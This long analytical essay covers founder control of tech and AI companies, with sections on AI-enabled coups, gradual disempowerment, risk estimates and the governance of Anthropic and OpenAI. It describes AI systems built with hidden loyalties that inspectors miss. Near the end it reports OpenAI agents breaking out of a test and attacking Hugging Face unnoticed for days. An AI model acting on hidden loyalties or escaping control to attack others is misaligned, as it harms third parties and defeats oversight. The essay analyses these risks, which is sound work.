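Musk had no legal power to close an agency. The White House told a court that he was an adviser who couldn't make decisions, and Musk said Trump had agreed to shut USAID down. In March 2025 a federal judge, Theodore Chuang, found that Musk had probably made some of the key decisions himself, including closing the headquarters, and that this probably violated the Constitution. An appeals court suspended Chuang's order ten days later. It thought Musk had probably acted as an adviser and that officials with proper authority had approved the decisions.

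Trump would probably still have cut foreign aid without Musk in his government. In his first term he asked Congress to cut it by about a third, and Congress refused. But USAID survived those four years, and closing it within weeks was not an obvious next step. Musk's team also seems to have made the cuts deeper than Rubio's instructions required. Rubio had exempted life-saving aid in late January, but in an early March memo Nicholas Enrich, then USAID's acting head of global health, blamed the failure to deliver it on obstacles created by DOGE and political appointees. At a cabinet meeting in February, Musk said his team had cancelled Ebola prevention by accident and restored it. Other officials disputed that it had fully resumed.

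The cuts stayed in place after Musk left the government at the end of May, and in July Congress cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid it had already approved. So Musk's role probably explains much of the speed of the cuts and some of the early deaths, but the president and Congress are responsible for what followed. The president could also dismiss Musk at any time, which nobody at SpaceX can do. The people who lost their medicine had no vote on the cuts, and they would have had none if a career official had made them.

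### Is such power wrong when it is used well?

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that such power is a harm in itself. In *Republicanism* (1997) he describes a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Pettit thinks it is absurd to call the slave free just because nobody interferes, since the slave still acts by the master's permission and has to hope that the master's mood doesn't change. On his view, people are free only if nobody can interfere with their choices at will.

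Pettit also argues that a slave who learns to please a cruel master becomes more comfortable but no freer. If freedom were the absence of interference, flattering the master into interfering less would make the slave freer. In Pettit's view, free people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

Interference is not always domination. If you ask a friend to keep the key to your drinks cabinet and return it only at a day's notice, the friend interferes with your choices, but on terms you control. Laws can work the same way when citizens have an effective and equal share of control over them. Pettit therefore objects to power that the people under it can't control, not to powerful institutions as such.

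Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that we can explain what is wrong with the slave's position without a new idea of freedom. A slave who must flatter the master has lost the option of both speaking plainly and being left alone, and they count that loss as ordinary interference. On their account, your freedom depends on how likely others are to stop you, so a master who would almost certainly never interfere, flattered or not, takes away very little of it. Pettit says that such a master still takes away a great deal.

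Another objection, made by Thomas Simpson in 2017, is that any large enough group of your neighbours could overpower you, so by Pettit's standard nobody has ever been free. This has force against the strict version of the theory, but it does not refute a weaker version in which domination comes in degrees and is worse when fewer people have to agree before they can act. Thousands of neighbours would have to organise themselves, whereas Musk reportedly needed only to give an engineer an order.

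Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on computing, is more concerned with what makes power legitimate than with whether it exists. In *Power and AI* he argues that companies increasingly govern people by using software to decide what each person sees and whom they can reach. He asks what the power is used for, how it is used and who uses it. Good purposes answer only the first question. The second is about procedure, such as whether rules are consistent and whether people can challenge a decision. The third is whether the people affected have authorised whoever is in charge. Lazar also argues that those who hold such power owe the public enough explanation to judge whether they are using it properly.

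A founder might own every vote in the company that runs the world's main AI assistant. She might also be wise and fair, and everybody might like every decision she makes.

| What the founder does | Pettit | Lazar |
|---|---|---|
| She decides in private | Users are dominated | Good purpose, but bad procedure and no authority |
| She publishes rules and hears appeals, but can scrap both | Users are still dominated | Good purpose and better procedure, but no authority |
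| Users elect a body that can overrule or remove her | Users are mostly free | Can pass on all three |

Lazar's account seems more useful for judging real companies, because under it partial improvements such as publishing Grok's prompts count for something. Pettit's account better explains why those improvements can seem inadequate, since the company could stop publishing at any time.

Both accounts imply that a founder's power can be a harm even when everyone likes her decisions. The agreement is another case of Gilens's coincidence, because users get what they want only while she wants it too. It would be different if her decisions matched their wishes because they could make her change course.

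### Can't people just leave?

Pettit accepts that the ability to leave protects people. A worker with ten possible employers doesn't have to please any one of them, as United Fruit's managers learned. A user who dislikes one AI assistant can switch to another in a few minutes. Where good alternatives exist, a founder has little more power over customers than a shopkeeper does.

Leaving doesn't work when people can only leave together, as with the students who wanted TikTok to disappear but wouldn't quit alone, or when no good substitute exists, as for the Ukrainian army in 2022. It also does nothing for people who were never customers. If X's feed changes how some Americans vote, those who have never used X still live under the resulting government. And leaving may not undo earlier effects, since users in the *Nature* experiment who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

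Employees have more power than customers, because a company can't easily replace its best engineers. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, although Page and Brin held most of the shareholder votes. But staff can also use this power to support a leader, as they did when they brought Altman back to OpenAI. They also answer to nobody outside the company.

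### Are good results enough?

Someone who cares only about results might say that a benevolent founder harms nobody, and that people who worry about domination are putting a principle above human welfare. Ukraine was better off with Starlink under Musk's control than without it. Many people who distrust companies welcomed Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on how the Pentagon could use its models.

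But nobody can know in advance that a founder will go on being benevolent, so results themselves can be a reason for checks. Suppose an unchecked founder produces 10 units of benefit if she stays good, and 60 units of damage if she or her successor turns bad. A check slows her down, so the benefit falls to 8, but it also halves the damage to 30. If the chance of her turning bad is 10%, leaving her alone is worth

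(0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 60) = 3

and checking her is worth

(0.9 × 8) − (0.1 × 30) = 4.2

The check is worth having whenever the chance of the bad case exceeds one in sixteen. Jones and Olken found that outcomes varied most under unconstrained rulers, which suggests that the bad case should be taken seriously.

If the risk is only 5%, the two ways of thinking disagree. Results alone favour leaving the founder unchecked, by 6.5 to 6.1, so people would want the check only if they valued control itself. A 2014 laboratory experiment by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz provides some evidence that they do. Participants valued making a decision themselves about 17% more than the money they could expect from it. The stakes were small, and the result doesn't prove that domination is bad, but it makes it hard to insist that people care only about what they receive.

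## Could control of advanced AI make a concentration of power permanent?

Even a founder whom nobody can dismiss needs other people to carry out decisions. Leopold II relied on sentries and chiefs to get rubber from Congo. When hardliners tried to seize control of the Soviet Union in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Companies depend on people too, as United Fruit's managers found when their workers kept leaving.

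This dependence makes many dictators govern badly. The most capable generals and officials are also the best placed to overthrow a ruler, so these dictators prefer loyal but mediocre ones. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Gunitsky argues that AI seems to offer a solution, because dictators could use it to monitor or replace their subordinates.

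If machines could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a ruler or an owner would no longer need those people's consent. An illegal plan would also generally be easier to keep secret, because fewer people would have to help with it. If each helper has a 2% chance of exposing the plan, it stays secret about 82% of the time with 10 helpers but only 13% of the time with 100. The true figures would differ because real conspirators choose each other for loyalty.

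### Seizing power deliberately

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to take over a government, even in an established democracy. The report was published by Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as planning strategy and designing weapons.

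The report describes three risk factors. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey them alone, so they would need few human supporters. Someone could give AI systems a hidden loyalty that inspectors fail to notice. A few insiders could keep the most powerful systems to themselves, which would leave everyone else without a comparable defence.

Heads of state and military officers could also take advantage of these conditions, but Davidson and colleagues think company leaders pose the greatest risk of hidden loyalties, especially once AI has replaced most of their employees. Today a founder who wanted to give an AI a hidden loyalty would need help from researchers, who could refuse or tell the authorities. If AI did most of the research, far fewer people could object, and a founder with a majority of the votes could replace any directors who did.

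Voting control matters less if the plot is secret, because a hired chief executive could attempt the same thing without the directors knowing. Abolishing dual-class shares would therefore remove only part of this risk.

A coup in one country would not by itself amount to extreme power concentration. *Extreme power concentration*, written by Hadshar for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today. Whoever seized one state would still face all the others, unless that state was already far ahead of them.

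### Wealth and control of information

A small group might also gain control without breaking any law, by becoming so rich that governments couldn't easily refuse it. In the extreme version that 80,000 Hours describes, one company or country outgrows the rest of the world. No company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income. Suppose one did, and its income then grew by 50% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%. It would have 99% of the total after about 24 years, or after about 14 if its income doubled every year.

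This is harder than compound growth makes it look. The company would have to stay ahead throughout, and its trading partners would have to gain very little. Nordhaus found that competition passes most of an innovation's value on to customers. That pattern would have to break down almost completely, and governments would have to leave most of the company's profits untaxed. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats a radical concentration of the world economy that breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. He thinks AI could also create a world of abundance and unprecedented freedom.

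80,000 Hours adds that the leader in AI might be able to claim resources in space before anyone else. SpaceX is an obvious candidate to do this, but nobody knows whether arriving first would give a lasting advantage.

Wealth would be more useful to a small group if other people couldn't tell what the group was doing with it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a possible version of this in which elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, choose what to invest in and shape what people believe.

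Voters who rely on AI for advice might not notice power becoming concentrated, particularly if events move too fast to follow without AI. The advice could favour the company that made the AI, either on purpose or because of careless training. Grok was a crude example, because it tended to look up Musk's opinions. But Gauthier and colleagues found that X's feed had a modest political effect. 80,000 Hours doubts that interference with people's understanding could produce extreme power concentration on its own, and calls this the least studied part of its argument.

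AI could also make voters harder to fool. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that citizens could use it to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many companies make good assistants. Someone who suspects one assistant of bias can check its answers against another's, unless both have the same owner or bias.

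### Drift without a plotter

Most people could also lose power without anybody trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people influence them directly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to underrate because no society has ever been without it.

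If AI gradually becomes cheaper and better than people at most jobs, a company that keeps its human staff would lose business to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens want. The companies would use their growing wealth to lobby for rules that let them automate more, which would make them richer still. Each decision may make sense for the person who makes it, yet people would end up unable to influence the institutions they live under. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss would be permanent, and that it could lead to human extinction because supporting people takes a lot of resources.

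Founders matter least in this version. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* follows Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. By that definition, the drift might leave nobody powerful, since a founder who refused to automate would lose to a rival who automated. Founder control might even slow the drift a little, because a founder whom nobody can dismiss can forgo profits for longer than a hired manager, as Zuckerberg did when he made Facebook show fewer viral videos.

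Oil-rich states offer a rough test of the claim about taxes, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many workers. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic than similar countries that did not. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the harm appears mainly after the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry from foreign companies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

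A government that doesn't need to tax workers seems to become less democratic in some conditions, but strong institutions can survive the change. Oil states may still be too reassuring a comparison for advanced AI, because even the richest of them needs human soldiers and officials, and a government with advanced AI might not.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who could use AI to invest it well. This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its income, but it is less comforting for most individuals, because only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of company shares. So even if the objection is right and humans keep control, wealth would be concentrated among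 a few of them.

People would also still have votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, relies on this when it argues that the remedies for disempowerment are mostly political. It also treats who will gain from automation as a hard, unsettled question. Retired people are an encouraging example because they keep a great deal of political influence after they stop working. But their countries still depend on other people's work, so their example doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work mattered.

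### Why might a regime outlive its founders?

Dictators eventually die, and their deaths have sometimes allowed countries to correct mistakes, as Mao's did in China. 80,000 Hours argues that a government run by AI could keep pursuing a dead ruler's aims indefinitely. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little against a state that didn't need human workers or soldiers, and a regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

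Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a detailed case for this kind of lock-in in 2022. They argue that computers could store a precise record of somebody's values, and that keeping and comparing many copies would prevent the record from gradually changing. AI systems could consult it when making new decisions. They think an institution of this kind could pursue the same aims for millions of years if it had enough power to defend itself.

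The argument depends on AI following the record faithfully, even in situations the founder never imagined. Written rules can't guarantee this. People still disagree about what the American constitution means, for example. Finnveden and colleagues suggest preserving a much more detailed record, such as a simulation of a person's mind, but nobody yet knows how to make such a simulation.

It also assumes that the rulers stay united and that no rival can challenge them. Twenty people who controlled the world might quarrel about what to make permanent. If two or more great powers survived, a regime that refused to change could fall behind.

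AI could make dictatorships much more stable without making any of them permanent. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year lasts 20 years on average. If AI cut that risk to 1%, the regime would last 100 years on average. To give it an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, AI would have to cut the annual risk to about 0.07%.

A regime doesn't have to be permanent to do lasting harm, though. The damage from Congo's rubber companies outlasted them by a century.

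Gunitsky doubts that AI can free a ruler from depending on people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and the ruler can't easily judge their work. He and the security expert Bruce Schneier compare these engineers to the Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors and eventually auctioned the throne. An engineer could delay a warning or adjust what the ruler sees. Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from foreign companies, whose governments might cut off access.

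This objection is strong against one person ruling alone with AI, but weaker against rule by a small group. The Praetorians could remove an emperor, but they gave ordinary Romans no say in who replaced him. Similarly, a ruler and a dozen indispensable engineers might share control among themselves. The objection would fail if AI learned to maintain itself. Gunitsky doesn't expect that in the foreseeable future, although he met a prominent AI researcher who did.

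### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, is one of the few attempts to put numbers on these routes. It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

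Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies make up about 8 of the 23 percentage points of risk, or roughly a third. Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders are less likely to succeed alone because their own government can see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them.

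The figure of 8 points may somewhat understate how much founders matter, because a head of government who wanted a company's help would need someone at the company to agree. A founder with full control could agree alone, or could refuse without fear of dismissal. But a company leader is not necessarily a founder, so the 8 points don't measure the risk from founder control.

The 23% is the judgement of one author, nonplus, who combined gut estimates with a simple model based on more detailed gut estimates, and gave wide ranges. Small differences of opinion can change this kind of estimate a lot. If a route to power has four steps, and each has a 50% chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the whole route has a 6% chance of succeeding. Raising the chance for each step to 70% raises the total to 24%.

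The 23% is also higher than the overall risk from these scenarios, because it assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. If, for example, the first has a 70% chance of happening and the second then has a 60% chance, there is a 42% chance of both. The overall risk from these scenarios would then be about 10%, including about 3% from those that involve only company leaders. A few people might also gain control if one of the conditions fails, which these figures don't include.

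Solving alignment could increase this danger. 80,000 Hours points out that people would have less reason to use AI to seize power if they feared it might turn on them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, asked a larger group of 272 experts a different question. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They could change their answers after seeing the other experts' answers and reasons.

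| | nonplus | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future | Centralised power causes catastrophic harm |
| Period | No fixed end date | Five years, to late 2030 |
| Main assumption | Superintelligence this century, with alignment solved | No additional safeguards aimed at AI |
| Who judged | One author | Between 34 and 163 experts for each risk |
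| Estimate | 23% | 18%, or 11% with practical safeguards |

The similar percentages don't confirm each other. In the survey, a financial loss of more than $100 billion is enough to count as catastrophic, a threshold below a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. An unfair distribution of AI's benefits could easily cost some people that much without anyone gaining permanent control. The survey's scale also covers the collapse of democracy worldwide, but the 18% doesn't show how likely the experts thought that was.

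The survey is better evidence that many specialists are worried than of how likely the outcome is. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the 24 risks, 23.5% picked centralised power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. But specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually concerned about it. The experts also disagreed more about the chance of catastrophe from centralised power than about risks with clearer precedents, such as cybercrime.

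The research on extreme power concentration comes from a small community. In 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the risk that AI might cause it. Hadshar helped write the profile and the report on coups, and Forethought published both that report and the 23% estimate, so these sources are not independent.

### Would rivals catch up in time?

The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, which would make it hard for a company to grow rich enough to dominate the world. But such a short lag might protect people less well against a sudden seizure of power. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in capability. For example, a three-month lead makes a company about 19% more capable than its rival if capability doubles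 every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

Capability isn't really a single number. This advantage would also last only while progress stayed fast. If progress levelled off, the rival would catch up three months later. The leader would have to turn its lead into lasting control before then, perhaps by keeping its best AI private and using it to develop weapons.

Much therefore depends on how far automated research can speed up progress. Experiments that need large amounts of computing power or real-world testing might keep progress slow. If so, the leading companies will probably stay close to each other, and this route to power will look much less plausible.

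### Could a government stop a company?

Governments can already restrict the leading AI companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. According to Gunitsky, Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer until the restrictions ended on 30 June. The co-founders' voting majority did not protect them from the order.

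This supports the view that company leaders are unlikely to take over alone. But a government can stop them only if it notices the danger and can manage without the company's help. Cotra imagines police and armed forces that rely entirely on one company's AI, because nothing else can protect them from AI of that quality. The US government's dependence on SpaceX to carry its astronauts is a milder example.

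A president who can make a company switch off its best model may also be able to demand special access to it. That is one reason to take the risk from heads of government more seriously than the risk from founders.

### How quickly could AI replace people?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate processes. Adoption tends to be slow because organisations have to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and jobs.

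Officials can also resist being replaced or watched. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or favouring their relatives. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

Slow adoption would make an automated army or government less likely in the near future and give voters more elections in which to respond. It protects less against a plot inside an AI company, which can use its own AI without waiting for others to adopt it. Some governments also intend to move fast. The United Arab Emirates said in 2026 that AI agents would run half of its federal government's operations within two years, though the announcement is not evidence of a working system.

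Slow adoption does not refute the argument about drift, because Kulveit and colleagues do not assume a sudden jump in what AI can do. A slower loss of influence would be easier to resist only if people noticed it and agreed on what to do.

### Would one dominant project be safer?

Some concentration could make advanced AI less dangerous. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a company without rivals would have less reason to neglect safety, which the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues also implies. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that fewer people would then be able to use AI to make biological weapons. Cotra thinks that keeping several companies at the same level would conflict with efforts to keep AI under human control, because a tighter race leaves less time for safety work.

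Suppose a single project would cut the chance of humans losing control of AI from 10% to 6%, but raise the chance of extreme power concentration from 5% to 10%. The single project is the better choice only if extreme power concentration is less than 80% as bad as losing control of AI.

People disagree about how bad permanent rule by a few people would be. Rulers with nothing to fear might have little reason to repress anyone, and AI could produce enough wealth for everybody to live well. But these rulers would have no need to keep their promises, and people willing to seize that much power may be unusually selfish or cruel. 80,000 Hours doesn't find the optimistic case very convincing.

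Competition to become the single project might also cancel some of the gain in safety. If competitors expect the winner to keep power indefinitely, each has more to lose by coming second, and so more reason to skip safety precautions. Supporters of a temporary monopoly on safety grounds also have to explain how it would end, since the people in charge might by then be able to refuse to give it up.

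## Can a company's own structure hold its founders in check?

A promise to give up power later means little if nobody can enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up bodies that are supposed to restrain their leaders and put a public mission ahead of profit. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

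### What must a public benefit corporation do?

Delaware law, which governs both companies, requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

The law doesn't say how much weight directors should give each of these. Suppose a safety delay would cost shareholders $1 billion. Directors could accept the delay because it protects the public or reject it as too expensive. A court would normally allow either decision if the directors were well informed and had no personal interest in the outcome.

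Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. They need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Before Anthropic listed, *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so $2 million would be about a millionth of the company. Many investors could therefore sue, but few have reason to complain that a company cared too much about profit. Members of the public can't sue on this ground, although they can sue under ordinary laws on negligence or fraud.

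It is hard to find a case in which such a lawsuit changed what a company did. The duty mostly protects directors who want to give up some profit for the public good. It may even give a controlling founder more freedom, because almost any decision serves at least one of the three interests. A founder with enough votes may also be able to drop the status altogether. Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

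### Who chooses the directors?

Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore each given a separate body power over the board.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | A trust elects four of seven, and the founders' Class F share normally decides the rest | A non-profit foundation appoints all of them |
| Who can remove the chief executive? | The board | The company's board, whose members the foundation can replace |
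| Who can change the rules? | Different groups for different rules, and a large majority of shareholders can end the trust | The company, but only with the foundation's consent for the most important changes |
| What happens in a conflict over safety? | The board can overrule management, and the trust can replace four directors | A foundation committee can halt a release |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the company's only Class T share, which has no financial value but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

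The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to the company's prospectus, they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They would have to persuade their four directors to dismiss him, or replace those directors with others who would. Even then, the founders could use their votes to keep him on the board.

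A majority of four to three is also easy to lose. The trust gained its majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. In May Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust still hadn't filled his seat on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break most ties. He probably couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would have kept him in his job anyway.

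One trustee has also gone to work for the company the trust oversees. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But a trustee who may later work for Anthropic has some reason to stay on good terms with its founders.

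Shareholders can end the trust if enough of them agree. In Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried calls this power a kill switch and says it makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who fear removal won't go too far. That reassures investors, but it makes the trust a weaker check on founders they support. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic has never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

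The exact conditions for ending it have been hard to establish. loops found no power to end it in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's agreement. Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust's terms were still secret. The prospectus added Class E shares, which give employees other than the founders a vote on a few matters. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, its power depends heavily on what the staff think of the founders.

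It is also unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, who had seen no explicit rule leaving this decision to the board. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit whose board chooses its own members, has more power on paper. It owns about 26% of OpenAI, but its control comes from separate Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. OpenAI confirmed these powers in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which it signed that October so that the state would not object to its restructuring.

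Under the agreement, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. This is much stricter than the usual duty to balance the two. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. But a commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that the company's articles don't define "safety and security decisions", so people could dispute when the strict rule applies.

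The foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto.

The foundation has a financial conflict of its own. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) put the foundation's stake at about $130 billion. At that value, a safety delay that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the foundation $13 billion it could have spent on charity.

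### Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove Altman?

In November 2023 an earlier version of this structure failed its most serious test. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote on its members. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. Altman had no special shares, so he should have been easy to dismiss.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft found out only shortly before the announcement.

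Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, but on Sunday night the board hired a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. It had given the staff no detailed reason for dismissing Altman. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees, even Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs to any of them who followed Altman and Brockman. By late Tuesday, four days after the dismissal, Altman had a deal to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

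Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. Employees often find it hard to leave a company together, because each has to find another job and hope the others follow. Microsoft could employ all of them, and it already had the computing power and the right to use OpenAI's technology. Staff also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. If most of the researchers had left, those shares might have become almost worthless.

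The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but depended on people who wanted him back. Changing who appoints the directors wouldn't solve this. Former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them, and if the board had been more open about this, it might have kept more of the staff on its side. But the employees might have backed him anyway, given what they stood to lose.

According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review blamed Altman's dismissal on a breakdown in trust between him and the board. People often describe it instead as a fight over AI safety. Fried argues that the attempt to remove Altman made OpenAI less safe by the directors' own standards, because the board lost its most safety-minded members and several leading researchers later left. Some of those researchers might have left anyway.

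Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, found only one earlier company that let self-appointed guardians of a mission overrule its investors. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave that company permanent rights to sell it there, and later spun off its whole ice-cream business. These directors also lost, although they were trying to restrain a parent company rather than a founder.

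### Has OpenAI's new structure worked better?

OpenAI's leaders didn't get everything they wanted from the restructuring. Their first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a duty to protect charities, and Delaware's review took more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In the end, the non-profit kept control.

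In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed the plan, counted 20 concessions. The group called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to the charity's mission. This is probably the best evidence that OpenAI's structure can restrain its leaders, but two state governments had to enforce that structure.

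The foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, a year after the agreement, found that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who is not on the company's board.

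If the foundation decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano could replace the company's directors only if at least four of the other nine, who include Altman, voted with them. Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board, but that can't be entirely true, because D'Angelo voted to dismiss him in 2023 and is still a director.

The critics concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not the intent behind them. They pointed out that Altman owns stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. The critics also said OpenAI had dissolved four of its safety teams in about two years. These are good reasons to want more independent directors, but they don't show that the foundation wanted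 to stop something and couldn't.

OpenAI says the non-profit remains in control and a successful business gives the non-profit more money for its mission. The shared directors must also take annual training, provided partly by the company's own compliance chief, on their duty to the mission. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals. But she says it is hard to tell how well OpenAI is run because it has to publish so little.

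The power to halt a release was also not enough in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The agents used experimental models that OpenAI had not released. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the foundation as defendants. It says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later. A safety committee can't stop an attack that the company hasn't noticed. Not For Private Gain (2026) has questioned whether the foundation has enough staff and access to oversee the company.

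Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the company's safety committee intervenes. As far as the public record shows, the committee has never halted a release against Altman's wishes. That might mean it is weak, or that Altman avoids proposing anything it would reject.

### What did Musk's lawsuit decide?

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission through the courts. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, donated tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. By then Musk owned a competitor, xAI, so he also had a commercial reason to sue.

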